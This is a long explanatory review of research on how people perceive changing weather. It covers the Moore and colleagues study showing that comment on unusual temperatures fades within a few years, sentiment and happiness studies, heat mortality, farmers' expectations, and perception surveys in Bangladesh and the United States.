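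Global warming does seem to have accelerated. In the American Geophysical Union's release *In a first, researchers confirm global warming has accelerated in last decade*, the statistician Grant Foster reported a "strong and statistically significant acceleration" since around 2015. After removing the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar variation, Foster's study estimated the recent rate at around 0.35°C per decade, up from just under 0.2°C, according to the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Significant Increase in Global Warming Rate Since 2015, Even with Natural Variability* (2026).

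With the invented weights, this change would raise the perceived anomaly from about 0.07 to 0.12°C. Ten years at the faster rate add about 0.15°C more warming than ten years at the old one, and this extra warming keeps accumulating, while the perceived anomaly might rise by only 0.05°C and then stay constant. People also experience local weather rather than the global average, and the variation in any one town would be much larger than 0.05°C.

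### The winter of 2018 to 2019

Climate Central's *How Was This Winter’s Cold Perceived?* (2019) was an early application of the rule to a real season. The nonprofit, which supplies climate information to journalists, worked with the researchers to compare the US winter of 2018 to 2019 with two baselines. The first was a perceived normal, which applied the study's weights to the winters of 2011 to 2017, and the second was the average for 1880 to 1929. The analysis covered December 3 to February 18 in 239 places across the contiguous United States.

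Two-thirds of the places (159 of 239) had more weeks that were cold by the perceived normal than by the historical average. The effect was especially strong in Hartford, Connecticut, and Springfield, Massachusetts, where Climate Central calculated that residents would have perceived over half of the winter as colder than the long record showed.

Climate Central described those residents as having "perceived" more cold weeks, but nobody asked them. The count is what the learning rule predicts from temperatures alone. Using 1880 to 1929 as the historical period also makes the contrast larger, because those years came before most of the warming and almost nobody alive in 2019 could remember them. Compared with 1981 to 2010, more weeks of the winter would have counted as cold, and the gap from the count based on the perceived normal would have been smaller.

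The official record also shows a mild winter overall. The *National Overview* from NOAA, the US government's weather and climate agency, puts the December to February average at 1.2°F (0.7°C) above the 20th-century average, in the warmest third of the 125-year record. During those months, an Arctic outbreak in late January brought Illinois its lowest temperature on record, −38°F (−39°C), and the country had its coolest February since 2010.

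In early March, Gallup (2019) asked Americans whether temperatures where they lived had been colder than usual, warmer than usual or about the same. Of those surveyed, 43% said colder and 20% said warmer. This gap is weaker support for the learning rule than it looks, because much of it came from the Midwest and West. More than 60% of people there said colder, but February was 5 to 6°F below the 20th-century average in those regions, so they could have given the same answer with a perfect memory.

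The East is a better test because it had a mild winter. NOAA's figures put the Northeast 1.0°F above normal for the season, yet 34% of Easterners told Gallup that it had been colder than usual and only 22% said warmer. The rule predicts a lean in that direction where recent winters had been warm. But 42% said it was about the same, and people may have remembered the bitter cold at the start of February, which closed some schools in the region, better than the many mild days around it. Gallup asked only about the winter as a whole, so its figures can't show whether a short memory of past winters or that cold spell explains the answers.

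## Do people get used to extreme temperatures, or only stop mentioning them?

After several cold winters in a row, people might stop commenting on the cold because it no longer bothers them much, now that they have bought better coats, insulated the attic and learned which days to stay home. Or they might be as cold and miserable as ever but no longer surprised. People post less about the weather in both cases, so counting posts can't show which has happened.

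If people comment less on extreme temperatures because they have adapted to the harm, that is good news, but not if they have only come to see the harm as normal. Moore and colleagues added that people who expect cold winters have good reason to prepare for them. If they still suffer, they probably lack good ways to protect themselves.

The researchers measured how bad the weather made people feel using expressed sentiment, the balance of positive and negative language in posts. This covered the same population, at the same scale, as their counts of weather posts. After several years with unusually cold weeks, another such week should lower sentiment less if people had adapted, but about as much as before if they had only stopped being surprised.

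### Scoring posts about everything else

The method came from a 2018 study of weather and mood by Baylis and colleagues, which used 2.4 billion Facebook updates from 2009 to 2012 and 1.1 billion Twitter posts from 2013 to 2016. For each day in the 75 largest US metropolitan areas, the researchers calculated how often users' posts contained a positive word and how often a negative one. They compared days of different temperatures within the same city and month.

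Positive language became more common as daily highs rose to 20°C and less common once they passed 30°C. Negative language did roughly the opposite, though the changes were smaller. A day below freezing reduced positive language on Twitter 62% as much as the October 2015 floods did in Charlotte, North Carolina, but the researchers warned against reading this comparison as a measure of overall harm.

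People use less positive language on Twitter on freezing days, partly because they complain about the cold. When Baylis and colleagues removed posts containing weather words, the drop was still about 84% as large, so most of it came from posts about other things.

The 2019 study needed to exclude posts about the weather from its measure of mood, because otherwise people mentioning the weather less could have looked like people adapting to it. Suppose that 10 of every 100 posts in a town's first cold week are complaints about the cold, and the other 90 are as cheerful as usual. The average mood of the posts drops. By the eighth cold year, residents have stopped complaining and write about football instead, so the average recovers, although nobody feels any warmer.

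Moore and colleagues scored the remaining posts with two tools that use word lists. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) counts words in categories such as positive and negative emotion. The Valence Aware Dictionary for Sentiment Reasoning (VADER) rates how positive or negative each word is and applies a few rules, such as reversing the rating of a word that follows "not". For each tool, they subtracted the negative score from the positive one. They then fitted the same kind of lag model they had used for comment, with metropolitan and smaller urban areas in place of counties.

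In cold seasons, colder-than-usual weeks made posts about other subjects more negative, as did hotter-than-usual weeks in hot, humid conditions. The effect persisted after five to ten years of the same anomaly, long after people had stopped commenting on the weather, and the researchers found no sign of adaptation over the 15 years the model covers. In UC Davis' account, Moore said that extreme temperatures "still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it".

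The evidence for that is less exact than the quotation suggests. The article shows the result as curves with shaded 95% confidence bands but does not state how much of the first year's effect remains after ten. The ten-year total combines the errors in every year's estimate, which is a particular problem for the smaller hot sample. If the effect on mood had shrunk by a fifth over a decade, the curve might well look flat, so the results do not rule out some adaptation. But the effect on how much people commented faded completely within the same period, and the effect on mood showed no comparable decline.

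### What word counts can measure

A sentiment score measures language, which is an unreliable guide to how any one person feels. In *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (2020), Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues tested several scoring methods against 1.73 million answers to Gallup's well-being surveys. Across 1,208 US counties, those whose tweets contained more of LIWC's positive words reported lower life satisfaction (a correlation of −0.21). Much of this came from three very common words, "lol", "love" and "good", which people use for many purposes besides expressing happiness. Counties that used more negative words also reported lower life satisfaction, as expected.

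This is a serious problem for ranking counties by happiness. It matters less for the weather studies, which compare a place with itself at different times, so a lasting local habit of writing "lol" doesn't affect the comparison. Weather could still change what people write without changing how they feel, but this would only affect the results if it happened in posts without weather words.

Bad weather also changes who posts. *Adverse weather amplifies social media activity* (Minor, Moro and Obradovich, 2023) found that Americans use social media much more in bad weather. If the extra posts come from bored or gloomy people stuck indoors, the average mood of posts falls even though no individual feels worse. *A 43-Million-Person Investigation into Weather and Expressed Sentiment in a Changing Climate* (Wang, Obradovich and Zheng, 2020) checked for this in data from Weibo, a Chinese platform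 similar to Twitter. It followed 554,363 users who had posted on more than 60 days in 2014, compared each user only with themselves, and found effects similar in shape and size to those in the city averages.

Sentiment scores are therefore a reasonable way to detect a change in a population's mood, if the sample is very large. They can't show how much suffering a given change represents. They also leave out people who don't post, including many old people, who are among the most vulnerable to extreme temperatures.

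### Heat and mood outside the United States

The largest recent study, *Unequal impacts of rising temperatures on global human sentiment* (Wang, Guetta-Jeanrenaud and colleagues, 2025), covers 1.2 billion Twitter and Weibo posts from 157 countries, all from 2019. The researchers used the language model BERT to score text in 65 languages from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), then averaged the scores for each of 2,988 locations and compared them with the local weather (Dizikes, 2025, *Study links rising temperatures and declining moods*).

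Moderate warmth improved mood in cooler regions. Above 35°C, however, sentiment fell by 25.0% in low- and middle-income countries and by 8.1% in high-income countries. The two groups were divided at the World Bank's threshold of $13,845 in annual national income per person. These percentages are changes in a score built from text, so a 25% fall doesn't mean people were a quarter less happy.

The gap between poorer and richer countries suggests that higher incomes give people some protection from heat. The projection allows for adaptation by assuming that heat affects people's mood less as their countries get richer. Even so, it estimates that warming will make average global sentiment 2.3% lower in 2100 than in 2019.

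That allowance is more an assumption about the future than an observation of people adapting. Posts from a single year can't show whether the same population minds heat less after five hot summers. Rich and poor countries also differ in ways other than their ability to buy air conditioners, such as how many people work outdoors. The projection could be too gloomy if people in hot, poor countries adapt faster than their incomes grow, or too hopeful if richer countries' advantage comes from something that economic growth doesn't bring.

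*The 2022 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* includes a longer series by Kelton Minor and Nick Obradovich, who analyzed 7.7 billion Twitter posts from 190 countries between 2015 and 2021. They compared posts during heatwaves and extreme rain with posts at other times, adjusting for place, month and date. In 2021, heatwave days raised the share of negative posts by 0.20 percentage points, the largest heatwave effect in the series. The report's headline gives the same figure as a fall in positive posts. Days of extreme rain lowered the share of positive posts by 0.26 points.

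Those averages are small, but individual disasters had much larger effects. The 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest raised negative sentiment by almost ten times as much as the average heatwave of 2015 to 2020. According to Minor's summary for the CPH Tech Policy Brief, an average heatwave raised negative language five times as much as the spring clock change, when people lose an hour of sleep, but reduced positive language by slightly less. The effect of heatwaves on negative posts was about ten times larger in Africa than in Europe.

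GovTech quoted Minor as saying he saw "very little evidence of adaptation" in these data. The next edition, *The 2023 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2023), found that the effect of heatwaves on mood had grown over eight years. If people were getting used to heatwaves, we would expect the effect to shrink.

However, a heatwave in 2022 may have been hotter than one in 2015, and the people using Twitter changed between those years. A growing average reaction could therefore hide some adaptation to heat of the same intensity. The figures also pool tens of thousands of localities, while the 2019 study was about how a place's recent history affects people's reactions there now.

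*The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* estimates that extreme heat harmed sentiment 53% more in 2023 than on average from 2006 to 2022. The researchers had changed their method. They estimated a single response to heat and applied it to each year's temperatures, so the estimated harm rises when there is more heat. The increase therefore measures exposure and doesn't show whether people adapted.

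### Mood and the local norm

A British study gives better evidence that people's reactions depend on what they are used to. In *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users*, Young, Arthur and Williams (2025) collected Twitter posts from 2021 containing the word "weather" and kept 401,160 after removing automated reports and posts from outside the UK. They scored each post's mood with a tool that learns how people use words in this kind of conversation, and matched each score with that day's weather.

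The researchers expressed each temperature as a distance from the local average for 2011 to 2020, in standard deviations. Mood was best at about 1.5 standard deviations above that average and fell sharply beyond 2, which is about 28°C in London. In degrees, mood peaked at a lower temperature in the north of the UK than in the south. Northerners also used stronger language at both extremes. After they adjusted for local climate and for how strongly people express themselves, the researchers found that the northern and southern mood curves nearly matched, and the correlation between the curves rose from 0.776 to 0.928.

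This looks like adaptation, since people in a cooler place prefer cooler weather. If the north warmed until it had the south's climate, its residents might come to enjoy those temperatures. But the comparison is between regions where housing, clothing and habits have had generations to fit the local weather, so it doesn't show how long the change would take. Young and colleagues said their series of posts was too short to study changes over time.

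They also scored the kind of post that Moore and colleagues excluded. A cheerful post about a warm day in Glasgow partly reflects how pleased people are to get one, which depends on what they expect. Posts about work or football should depend less on those expectations. So talk about the weather could follow the local norm while the weather's effect on the rest of people's lives barely changes.

The local norm in this study is also an average over the whole year, so an ordinary hot day in July counts as far above normal. The results therefore reflect how hot a day is for Glasgow or London more than how unusual it is for the time of year. The Chinese study by Wang, Obradovich and Zheng separated the seasons and found that days above 35°C lowered mood more in spring than in summer. People may find the same heat easier after a few weeks of it. That would be a real adjustment, but they might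 have to make it again every year.

### Heat deaths and air conditioning

The strongest evidence that people adapt to heat comes from death records. In *Adapting to Climate Change*, Barreca, Clay and colleagues (2016) found that the extra deaths caused by a day averaging above 80°F (27°C) fell by 75% in the United States during the 20th century. Almost all of the decline came after 1960, and the spread of home air conditioning explained essentially all of it. In *Heat-related mortality in Europe during 2023 and the role of adaptation in protecting health*, Gallo and colleagues (2024) estimated that heat killed about 48,000 people in Europe in 2023, and that the toll would have been 80% higher without the adaptation since the start of the century.

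Heat deaths can rise even if heat becomes less deadly at any given temperature, because there is more heat and there are more old people. The 2022 Lancet Countdown report estimated that annual heat deaths among people over 65 rose by 68% worldwide between 2000–2004 and 2017–2021. That estimate is based on a general relationship between temperature and death, so it would be the same whether or not a population had learned to cope better.

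People in some places have clearly adapted in the sense that matters most, survival, yet studies of mood find little or no adaptation. Both results can be true, partly because they concern different people. Heat kills mainly the old, and younger people write most of the social media posts used to measure mood. Al-Ahdal, Barman and colleagues (2025), in *The association of climate-induced stressors on risk of negative sentiment*, compared weekly negative sentiment in European regions with temperature and estimated heat deaths from 2015 to 2022. The risk of negative sentiment rose by 0.36% in the hottest weeks, when highs exceeded 26.9°C. They found no significant link between negative sentiment and heat deaths, and suggested that the people most at risk rarely use the platform.

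Measures that prevent deaths may also do little for mood. Heat warnings and better hospital care save lives without making the weather any more pleasant, and a hot walk to the bus stop is just as unpleasant for someone with a cool bedroom. Mood also responds to temperatures that kill hardly anyone.

The Chinese study tested whether heating and air conditioning protect people's mood from extreme temperatures. Cities north of a line along the Huai River and the Qinling Mountains receive heavily subsidized central heating in winter, while those south of it do not. Near that line, cold days lowered mood in the southern cities but had no significant effect in the northern ones, so sentiment scores can pick up adaptation when it works. In summer, heat lowered mood about as much in cities with more air conditioners per household as in cities with fewer. The researchers noted that air conditioning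 was still much less common than in richer countries, and that people without it at home may go to cooled shops and offices.

Sleep data show a similar pattern to the mood data, but don't depend on the words people choose. Minor's brief also describes a study of 47,628 people in 68 countries whose wristbands recorded more than seven million nights of sleep. People slept less on warmer nights, did not make up the loss in the following week, and did not seem to adapt over the summer. Those who lived in hotter climates lost more sleep per degree.

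The findings also cover different lengths of time. American heat deaths fell over decades, as air conditioning spread from a few homes to most. The 2019 study looked for adaptation over at most 15 years, in a country where 87% of households already had air conditioning by 2014–2015. Most Americans had already made the change that saved the most lives, so they had less left to do in response to a few more hot summers.

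## Have other studies found the same window of a few years?

The window of two to eight years comes from a single analysis of American social media posts. Scopus, a database of academic papers, lists 176 works that cite Moore and colleagues, but no direct repeat of their analysis has been found. A repeat would use posts from later years or another country to estimate how each past year's temperature affects how much people post about the weather now.

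Such a study has also become harder to do. Young and colleagues collected their British posts through an interface that Twitter offered to academic researchers, which they note has since been retired. Researchers who saved posts with locations from later years could still run the analysis, but anyone starting now would need another source.

Other researchers have used past weather to define a normal when explaining things such as happiness, wind-related posts or farm wages. The most detailed of these studies suggests a memory much longer than a few years.

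### A normal built from a whole life

Chen, Tan-Soo and Ye (2023), in *Adaptation cannot keep pace with projected temperature increase*, defined normal weather separately for each person, based on the weather that person had lived through. They used answers from the 2010, 2014 and 2018 rounds of the China Family Panel Survey, which Peking University runs in 162 counties. To know each person's weather history, they kept only respondents who had lived in one place since birth. This left 26,583 observations, three for each of 8,861 people.

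The survey asked people to rate their happiness, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 1 to 5. For each interview, they took the average temperature over the previous 30 days and subtracted the person's normal. That normal was the average for the same 30 days in every year from the person's birth to the year before the interview. For a 25-year-old who answered at the end of August 2014, it was the average of the Augusts from 1989 to 2013. For a 60-year-old neighbor who answered on the same day, it also included the Augusts from 1954 to 1988.

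The researchers compared each person's answers only with their answers in other years, so a lasting tendency to be cheerful or gloomy doesn't affect the result. They also included a term for each interview date, to remove the effect of anything that affected the whole country that day. Happiness fell by 0.023 points, or about 2% of a standard deviation, for each 1°C above the lifetime normal.

This effect is small. Physical discomfort in the previous two weeks lowered happiness by 0.092 points, four times as much. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 4% of a standard deviation. Almost all of the effect came from months hotter than the person's normal, and cooler months made no significant difference.

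Chen and colleagues then replaced the lifetime normal with the average of the last few years, using the same number of years for everybody. With references of two to ten years, the anomalies had no significant effect on happiness. As they added more years, the estimate moved toward the lifetime result, then away from it when the reference became too long. They attributed the weak results for short references to the fact that these leave out around 87% of respondents' lives.

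They also found that temperatures from ages 18 to 40 had the largest effect, and temperatures after 40 mattered less.

This is hard to reconcile with a short window. The learning rule from the 2019 study gives no weight to weather from more than eight years ago, so the weather of a 60-year-old's youth shouldn't matter. The rule also gives a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old in the same county the same normal. If it fully described people's sense of normal, a reference period of a few years should have predicted happiness best, but in the Chinese data it predicted happiness worst.

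### Can the different outcome explain the conflict?

The Chinese result is good evidence that a short reference period doesn't work for happiness, but weaker evidence that people use their whole lives instead. When Chen and colleagues also tried a fixed baseline, using the average of 1980 to 2000 as everybody's normal, the effect was 0.028 points per degree. That was slightly larger than with the lifetime normal, and the margin of error was slightly smaller. They took this as a sign that a fixed baseline overstates the harm by ignoring people's recent experience, but it could equally mean that people respond to the heat itself, whatever they are used to.

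Their design can't easily separate these explanations because it compares people with themselves over eight years at most, and each person's lifetime average is an almost fixed baseline over that time. For a 40-year-old, four more years make up only about a tenth of the average.

The age pattern is also uncertain. When the researchers calculated normal weather from birth up to a chosen age, the effect was largest for cutoffs of about 24 to 26 and no longer significant from about 32. Yet the effect was significant when they used the full lifetime, which includes later years for most people. These results suggest that early adulthood may matter, but they don't measure how long people remember.

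Distinguishing people's happiness from how much they comment on the weather resolves much of the conflict. The Chinese survey didn't measure whether the weather seemed unusual. A farmer in Henan could find a hot August unsurprising after several others like it and still feel worse than in the cooler Augusts of twenty years ago. Moore and colleagues found this difference in American posts, where comment on the weather faded within a few years but the effect on mood did not. If mood hasn't adjusted after ten years, it doesn't depend on a comparison with only the last five, so their mood result would lead us to expect short reference periods to fail in China.

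Suppose mood depends on a lifetime average of the weather, and a 50-year-old has just lived through ten unusually cold Januaries in a row. Those ten years are a fifth of the person's life, so their normal has moved a fifth of the way toward the new cold, and another such January should lower their mood about four-fifths as much as the first did. The 2019 study could easily have missed a change that small. For a 25-year-old, though, ten years are two-fifths of a lifetime, and the effect should shrink by 40%. Twitter users are younger than the population as a whole, so Moore and colleagues had a fair chance of seeing some fading if mood worked this way. They saw none, which fits a fixed standard slightly better than a lifetime average.

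One finding in the Chinese data goes the other way. Hot days reduced happiness less in 2014 than in 2010, and less again in 2018, which looks like adaptation within eight years. But the survey changed its happiness question from a 5-point to a 10-point scale after 2010, and rescaling the answers may not have made them fully comparable. Incomes and homes also changed over those years, so people may have become better protected from heat without any change in what they considered normal weather.

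The studies also cover different seasons. Interviewers did most of the Chinese survey in summer and fall, and the average temperature before an interview was 23.7°C. The American window comes from cool and cold weeks. Even if both studies had measured the same outcome, we could learn little from them about whether people remember heat and cold for the same length of time.

### Local expectations of wind and storms

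Social-media research on other kinds of weather supports the idea that people judge conditions against an expectation, but it doesn't show how many years of past weather that expectation is based on.

For *A social Beaufort scale to detect high winds using language in social media posts* (2021), Weaver, Williams and Arthur collected 53.4 million posts containing "wind", "gale", "windstorm", "hurricane" or "tornado" from March 2017 to the start of 2019. They removed reposts, automated weather reports and posts without a British location, which left 109,849. They then matched each post whose location was precise enough to wind speeds at the nearest of 135 weather stations.

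The wind speeds at which people posted about wind varied greatly from place to place, but the differences mostly disappeared when the researchers divided each speed by the average at its station. Across the country, people posted about wind at an average of about 1.3 times the usual local speed. A wind that Londoners call a howling gale may go unmentioned in northwest Scotland, where it is common.

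This result clearly shows that expectations depend on place, but it doesn't show how many years of weather they are based on. Northwest Scotland has been windier than London for as long as anyone can remember, so its residents would have the same high expectations whether they relied on the last three winters or the last fifty. Moore and colleagues could estimate a window only because American counties had warmed unevenly. Weaver and colleagues considered 20 months too short for climate change to alter the wind much, though they noted that "today's high wind may be tomorrow's light breeze".

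Young and colleagues also cite research showing that extreme weather becomes less notable as it becomes more frequent. They say the evidence is from social media, but it comes from a survey of the largest US transit agencies in 2016 and 2019, combined with federal storm records. Agencies saw more risk in hazards that recur often, strike a wide area and arrive quickly. However, there were signs that they came to treat such hazards as normal when they were frequent and only moderately severe. Agencies also paid little attention to slow hazards such as extreme heat.

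This suggests that organizations can normalize weather too, including transit agencies that have to keep buses running through it. But two surveys three years apart can't show how quickly that happens, and an agency's sense of risk depends on its budget, staff and past repairs as well as people's memories.

### How many years do farmers use?

Farmers choose crops and planting dates before they know what the season's weather will be, so economists can infer from those choices which past years farmers base their expectations on.

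The calculation resembles the learning rule, with rainfall in place of temperature. A farmer who remembered 30 years and trusted them equally would give each a weight of 1/30, so a single drought would barely change next year's plan. If the farmer gave recent years more weight, last year's drought would affect the plan a lot.

Most of the evidence suggests that people give recent years more weight. The economist Xinde Ji, in *Essays on the Economics of Climate Change, Water, and Agriculture*, related farmers' choices of crops and acreage to the weather and water supply of earlier years. Farmers reacted to recent fluctuations much more than they would have had they planned around the long-run average. Ji attributed this partly to the availability heuristic, the habit of giving more weight to events that come to mind easily.

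Kala (2017), in *Learning, Adaptation, and Climate Uncertainty*, studied how Indian farmers use rainfall to decide when to plant. In the best-supported model, farmers are unsure what kind of climate produces their rainfall and allow for several possibilities. According to Saha, Won and Taylor (2025), in *Have you ever seen the rain?*, Kala's model gives more weight to recent rain and predicted farmers' behavior better than standard learning models.

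Saha and colleagues compared Indian rainfall with the previous three years instead of the usual 30-year reference. They used wage records from 542 districts between 1993 and 2017. In districts where the sowing season was unusually dry and the harvest season unusually wet by this standard, wages were 5.2% lower for male field workers and 4.1% lower for female ones.

The three years are not independent support for a short window, because Saha and colleagues took the number from earlier work instead of estimating it from what farmers remember. That work, by Brey and colleagues, found that the effects of monsoon shocks on yields, wages and food prices in India are best modeled over three years. A drought can affect wages for three years by emptying wells and savings, even if everybody remembers the previous thirty years perfectly.

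Farmers also have good reason to favor recent years, because those years predict the next season better in a changing climate. Salerno and colleagues (2022) compared Ugandan farmers' memories of when rain fell with satellite estimates. Farmers who remembered recent seasons accurately had higher yields in the current year, but accurate memory of rainfall one or two decades earlier had no such benefit. So a farmer may plan around the last few years because it improves yields, while knowing that the rains used to come earlier. Planting decisions reflect what people expect next, which isn't always what they consider normal.

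*Shifting Seasons* (Kim Taveras, 2025) found that African farmers often don't keep up with a steady shift in the seasons. If they did update within a few years, they should at least keep up with such a shift. The study combined weather records with farm surveys from six countries and found that the rainy season now starts later than in 1979, by about 6 days in Tanzania and more than 25 in Nigeria. Each week of delay reduced yields by about 2%, but farmers planted only about half a day later in response. Correcting for the coarse, monthly survey data made the estimated adjustment somewhat larger, though still modest.

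Farmers were no more likely than usual to report a bad shock to their crops when the rains were late, unless the delay was exceptional, and even then they tended to call it a drought. The losses occurred only in places where the rainy season had been starting later over the long term, where people with short memories should have come to expect a late start. Early rain followed by a dry spell may have misled farmers there, since Kim Taveras found that this pattern prompted them to plant too soon. The study doesn't estimate a window, but it shows that people can fail to notice a gradual change without having adjusted to it, so a short memory isn't the only reason people miss trends.

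### Weak points in the 2019 design

No other study has estimated the window for comment, so the estimate's reliability depends on the design of the 2019 study. Several objections could change the estimate, and Moore and colleagues answer some of them.

The main text of their article doesn't cover who uses Twitter. Their sample includes only posts with a device location, which leaves out most users. In the British wind data, only about 5% of posts carried any location. The county terms in the regression can't correct for this if people who share their location forget the weather faster than everybody else. If older people draw on weather from further back, as the Chinese age results hint, a sample with few old people would make the public's window look shorter than it is.

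People who move create a related problem, because the 2019 study uses each county's weather history rather than each person's. Chen and colleagues found that the measured effect of temperature anomalies generally grew as they limited their sample to people whose past locations were more certain, which shows that wrong histories make the effect look smaller.

In the American data, this error gets worse the further back one looks. If 5% of a county's users are new each year, about a third of today's users would have lived elsewhere eight years ago, and nearly half twelve years ago. Weather from those years would appear to affect comments less than it really does among people who lived through it, so memory would seem shorter than it is. This bias probably can't explain the whole result, though. More than half of users would already have lived there twelve years ago, and many of the others would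 have moved from places with similar weather, so a strong memory of that period should still have left some trace.

News coverage is harder to rule out, even though media organizations wrote under 5% of the posts. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that if editors decide which weather is newsworthy, some of the fading could reflect editors' judgment instead of residents' expectations. They reply that public attention is short-lived either way, so the opportunities to pass climate policy are too. That supports their point about politics, but the two to eight years may still partly measure how long editors keep treating unusual weather as news.

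In the British wind study, the daily number of posts near Northolt in London that contained the wind words had a correlation of only 0.25 with the local wind speed. When Weaver and colleagues counted only posts whose language suggested strong wind, the correlation rose to 0.57. They thought people were mostly responding to the wind around them, but posts about wind rose and fell together across the country, and news of approaching storms such as Hurricane Ophelia may have caused some of that. Moore and colleagues' regression accounts for national changes only with a term for each year, so a week of heavy national news coverage could still affect their counts.

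The fading itself is also inferred from less than three years of posts, and nobody has yet checked it against long-term data from the same places.

The imprecise estimate for hot weather matters more because heat accounted for nearly all of the effect in the Chinese survey. Using the cold-weather weights was a cautious choice for estimating how quickly people stop commenting on the weather, but not for estimating how quickly they stop minding heat. The Chinese data suggest that this second change takes decades, if it happens at all.

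Finally, the study covers only average temperatures. Moore and colleagues note that storms, droughts, wildfires and floods may be more memorable and therefore less likely to come to seem normal. The survey of transit agencies suggests this is only partly true, since agencies showed signs of getting used to frequent moderate events. The window of two to eight years therefore shouldn't be applied to floods or wildfire seasons without a separate estimate.

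### Window lengths by outcome

The studies differ most in what they measured, and only a few of them tested the length of the window at all.

| Outcome | Study | Past weather that mattered | How researchers arrived at the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about the weather, United States | Moore and colleagues | 2 to 8 years ago, mostly 2 to 4 | Estimated each year's effect |
| Mood in posts on other subjects, United States | Moore and colleagues | No sign of adjustment within 15 years | Estimated each year's effect, imprecisely |
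| Self-rated happiness, China | Chen and colleagues | A lifetime or a fixed period; not the last 2 to 10 years | Compared several references |
| Posts about wind, Britain | Weaver and colleagues | The local average | Used the 20 months of data they had |
| Crop yields, Uganda | Salerno and colleagues | Recent seasons; not 1 to 2 decades ago | Compared recent and older recall |
| Farm wages, India | Saha and colleagues | The last 3 years | Chose it in advance, from earlier research |

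The evidence suggests that people compare weather with the last few years when they remark on it or plan for it, but that their feelings about it adjust over decades or not at all. Only the estimate for posts gives a weight to each past year, and no other team has checked it. The short windows also differ. The previous year's weather hardly affected how much Americans commented, but it is the first year that Saha and colleagues include, and the farmers Ji studied reacted most to recent conditions.

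The outcomes differ greatly when warming continues for a long time. With the invented weights used earlier and steady warming of 0.06°C a year, the weather seems only 0.21°C warmer than normal to a person of any age. If a 40-year-old judged by a lifetime average instead, their sense of normal would be about 20 years out of date. The weather would seem 1.2°C warmer than normal to them, and that difference would keep growing as they aged.

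Chen and colleagues projected happiness in China, assuming that people use a lifetime average as their sense of normal weather. Warming kept lowering happiness throughout the century in their middle and high emissions scenarios. People's sense of normal caught up only in the net-zero emissions scenario, where warming slows enough for the effect to disappear by around 2080.

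## Does silence about the weather mean people miss climate change?

Moore and colleagues mainly measured how much people post about a week's weather. Remarking on the weather, perceiving a trend and believing in climate change are separate things. Somebody who no longer mentions a mild January may still tell a pollster that winters used to be colder. Somebody else may have noticed nothing about the local winters but, after thirty years of reading about climate change, be sure that the planet is warming. The learning rule in the study predicts how unusual a week will seem to people, but not what they would say in a survey or how they would vote.

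### Most people say it is getting warmer

Peter Howe, a geographer at Utah State University who studies how people understand the climate, made this objection when the 2019 study came out. He told Grist that the fading effect was real but that its relationship to people's perceptions and opinions was unclear. In his own surveys, people in 89 countries could tell when overall temperatures were rising.

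Moore replied in the same article that people's experience of the weather is "not the dominant piece of information they use". By Moore's account, the study implies only that weather alone won't persuade people who do nothing to inform themselves, not that nobody will believe in climate change.

Howe's surveys and the Twitter data can both be right, since only the surveys prompt people to think back. But people who have heard that the world is warming may assume that their town is too, and answer the surveys without consulting their memories.

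Some studies have compared people's answers with local weather records. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviews 73 papers published since 2006. In one, Oklahoma residents could tell whether a season had been unusually warm or wet, although political ideology biased their answers. Norwegians' impressions of their seasons also closely matched the measurements, with a similar bias.

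Floridians did worse with trends. The temperature trend they perceived had no association with the actual trend of the previous five years, though they faintly detected changes in rainfall. In the invented climate used earlier, which warms by 0.06°C a year, five years add 0.3°C, about as much as a single year typically differs from the trend, so even someone who remembered those five years perfectly could easily miss the warming.

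### A test in Bangladesh

A survey along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh gives a clearer test, because temperatures there had fallen over the period the survey asked about but risen over a longer one. Freihardt (2024), in *Perceptions of environmental changes among a climate-vulnerable population from Bangladesh*, reported interviews from June and July 2021 with 1,698 household heads in 36 places. Their average age was 48, most had no more than primary schooling, and 56% lived mainly from farming.

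Freihardt asked respondents whether the temperature in their village had changed over the past 20 years, and if so, how. Of those who answered, 93% said it had risen, 4% saw no change and 2% said it had fallen.

Climate records show that the average temperature fell by 0.036°C a year between 2001 and 2020, or about 0.7°C in total, because the first of those two decades was exceptionally hot. Over the longer period from 1951 to 2020, it rose by 0.006°C a year, or about 0.4°C in total. Fifteen of the last 20 years were warmer than the average for 1951 to 1990. Nearly everybody was therefore wrong about the period the question covered, but right if they were thinking of their whole lives. Freihardt could not tell which period people had in mind.

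Either way, the villagers don't seem to have compared the present with the last few years. For a steady fall of 0.036°C a year, the learning rule with the invented weights makes each year seem roughly 0.1°C cooler than normal. If they had answered from such a short memory, they should have leaned toward "cooler" or "no change", but hardly anyone gave either answer. The learning rule may still describe what these villagers find remarkable in a given week, but not what they say about change.

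They may not have accurately remembered an older climate, though. A rise of 0.4°C over 70 years is small compared with the usual differences between years, so people judging independently should have disagreed more than they did. They also got other trends wrong in a way that suggests a general sense that things were getting worse. Summer monsoon rain had declined since 1951, with no clear trend in the last 20 years, yet 57% said it had increased.

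Their estimates of riverbank erosion were further off. On average, they thought the river had eroded 846 meters of the nearest bank in 2020, while satellite images showed 53 meters. About half (49%) said that erosion had increased over five years in places where it had decreased. People whom erosion had personally harmed made the largest errors, and Freihardt suggested that the strong emotions of losing a house or a field distort memory. Someone who has lost land to the river might well say that the weather has become hotter too, even if it hasn't.

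The heat that farmers felt may also have changed differently from what the records show. The records are monthly air temperatures averaged over areas about 50 km across, and they leave out humidity and shade.

The survey gives some evidence against the idea that people report warming only because they have heard about climate change. Of the respondents, 965 (62%) had never heard the term "climate change", and 93% of those also said it had become warmer. Respondents who knew the term reported slightly stronger warming, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. But villagers can also pick up a shared opinion from each other, which might explain why they agreed so closely.

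### Belief affects the weather people report

In the United States, where people have heard a great deal about climate change, their beliefs about it affect the weather they report having had. In *Who remembers a hot summer or a cold winter?*, Howe and Leiserowitz (2013) studied memories of the summer of 2010. People who believed that global warming was not happening were significantly less likely to say that the summer had been warmer than normal, even after adjusting for the local climate and for differences such as age. NASA (2013) noted in a blog post that the most determined disbelievers were only 18% of the population, and suggested that the other 82% were finding hot summers harder to forget.

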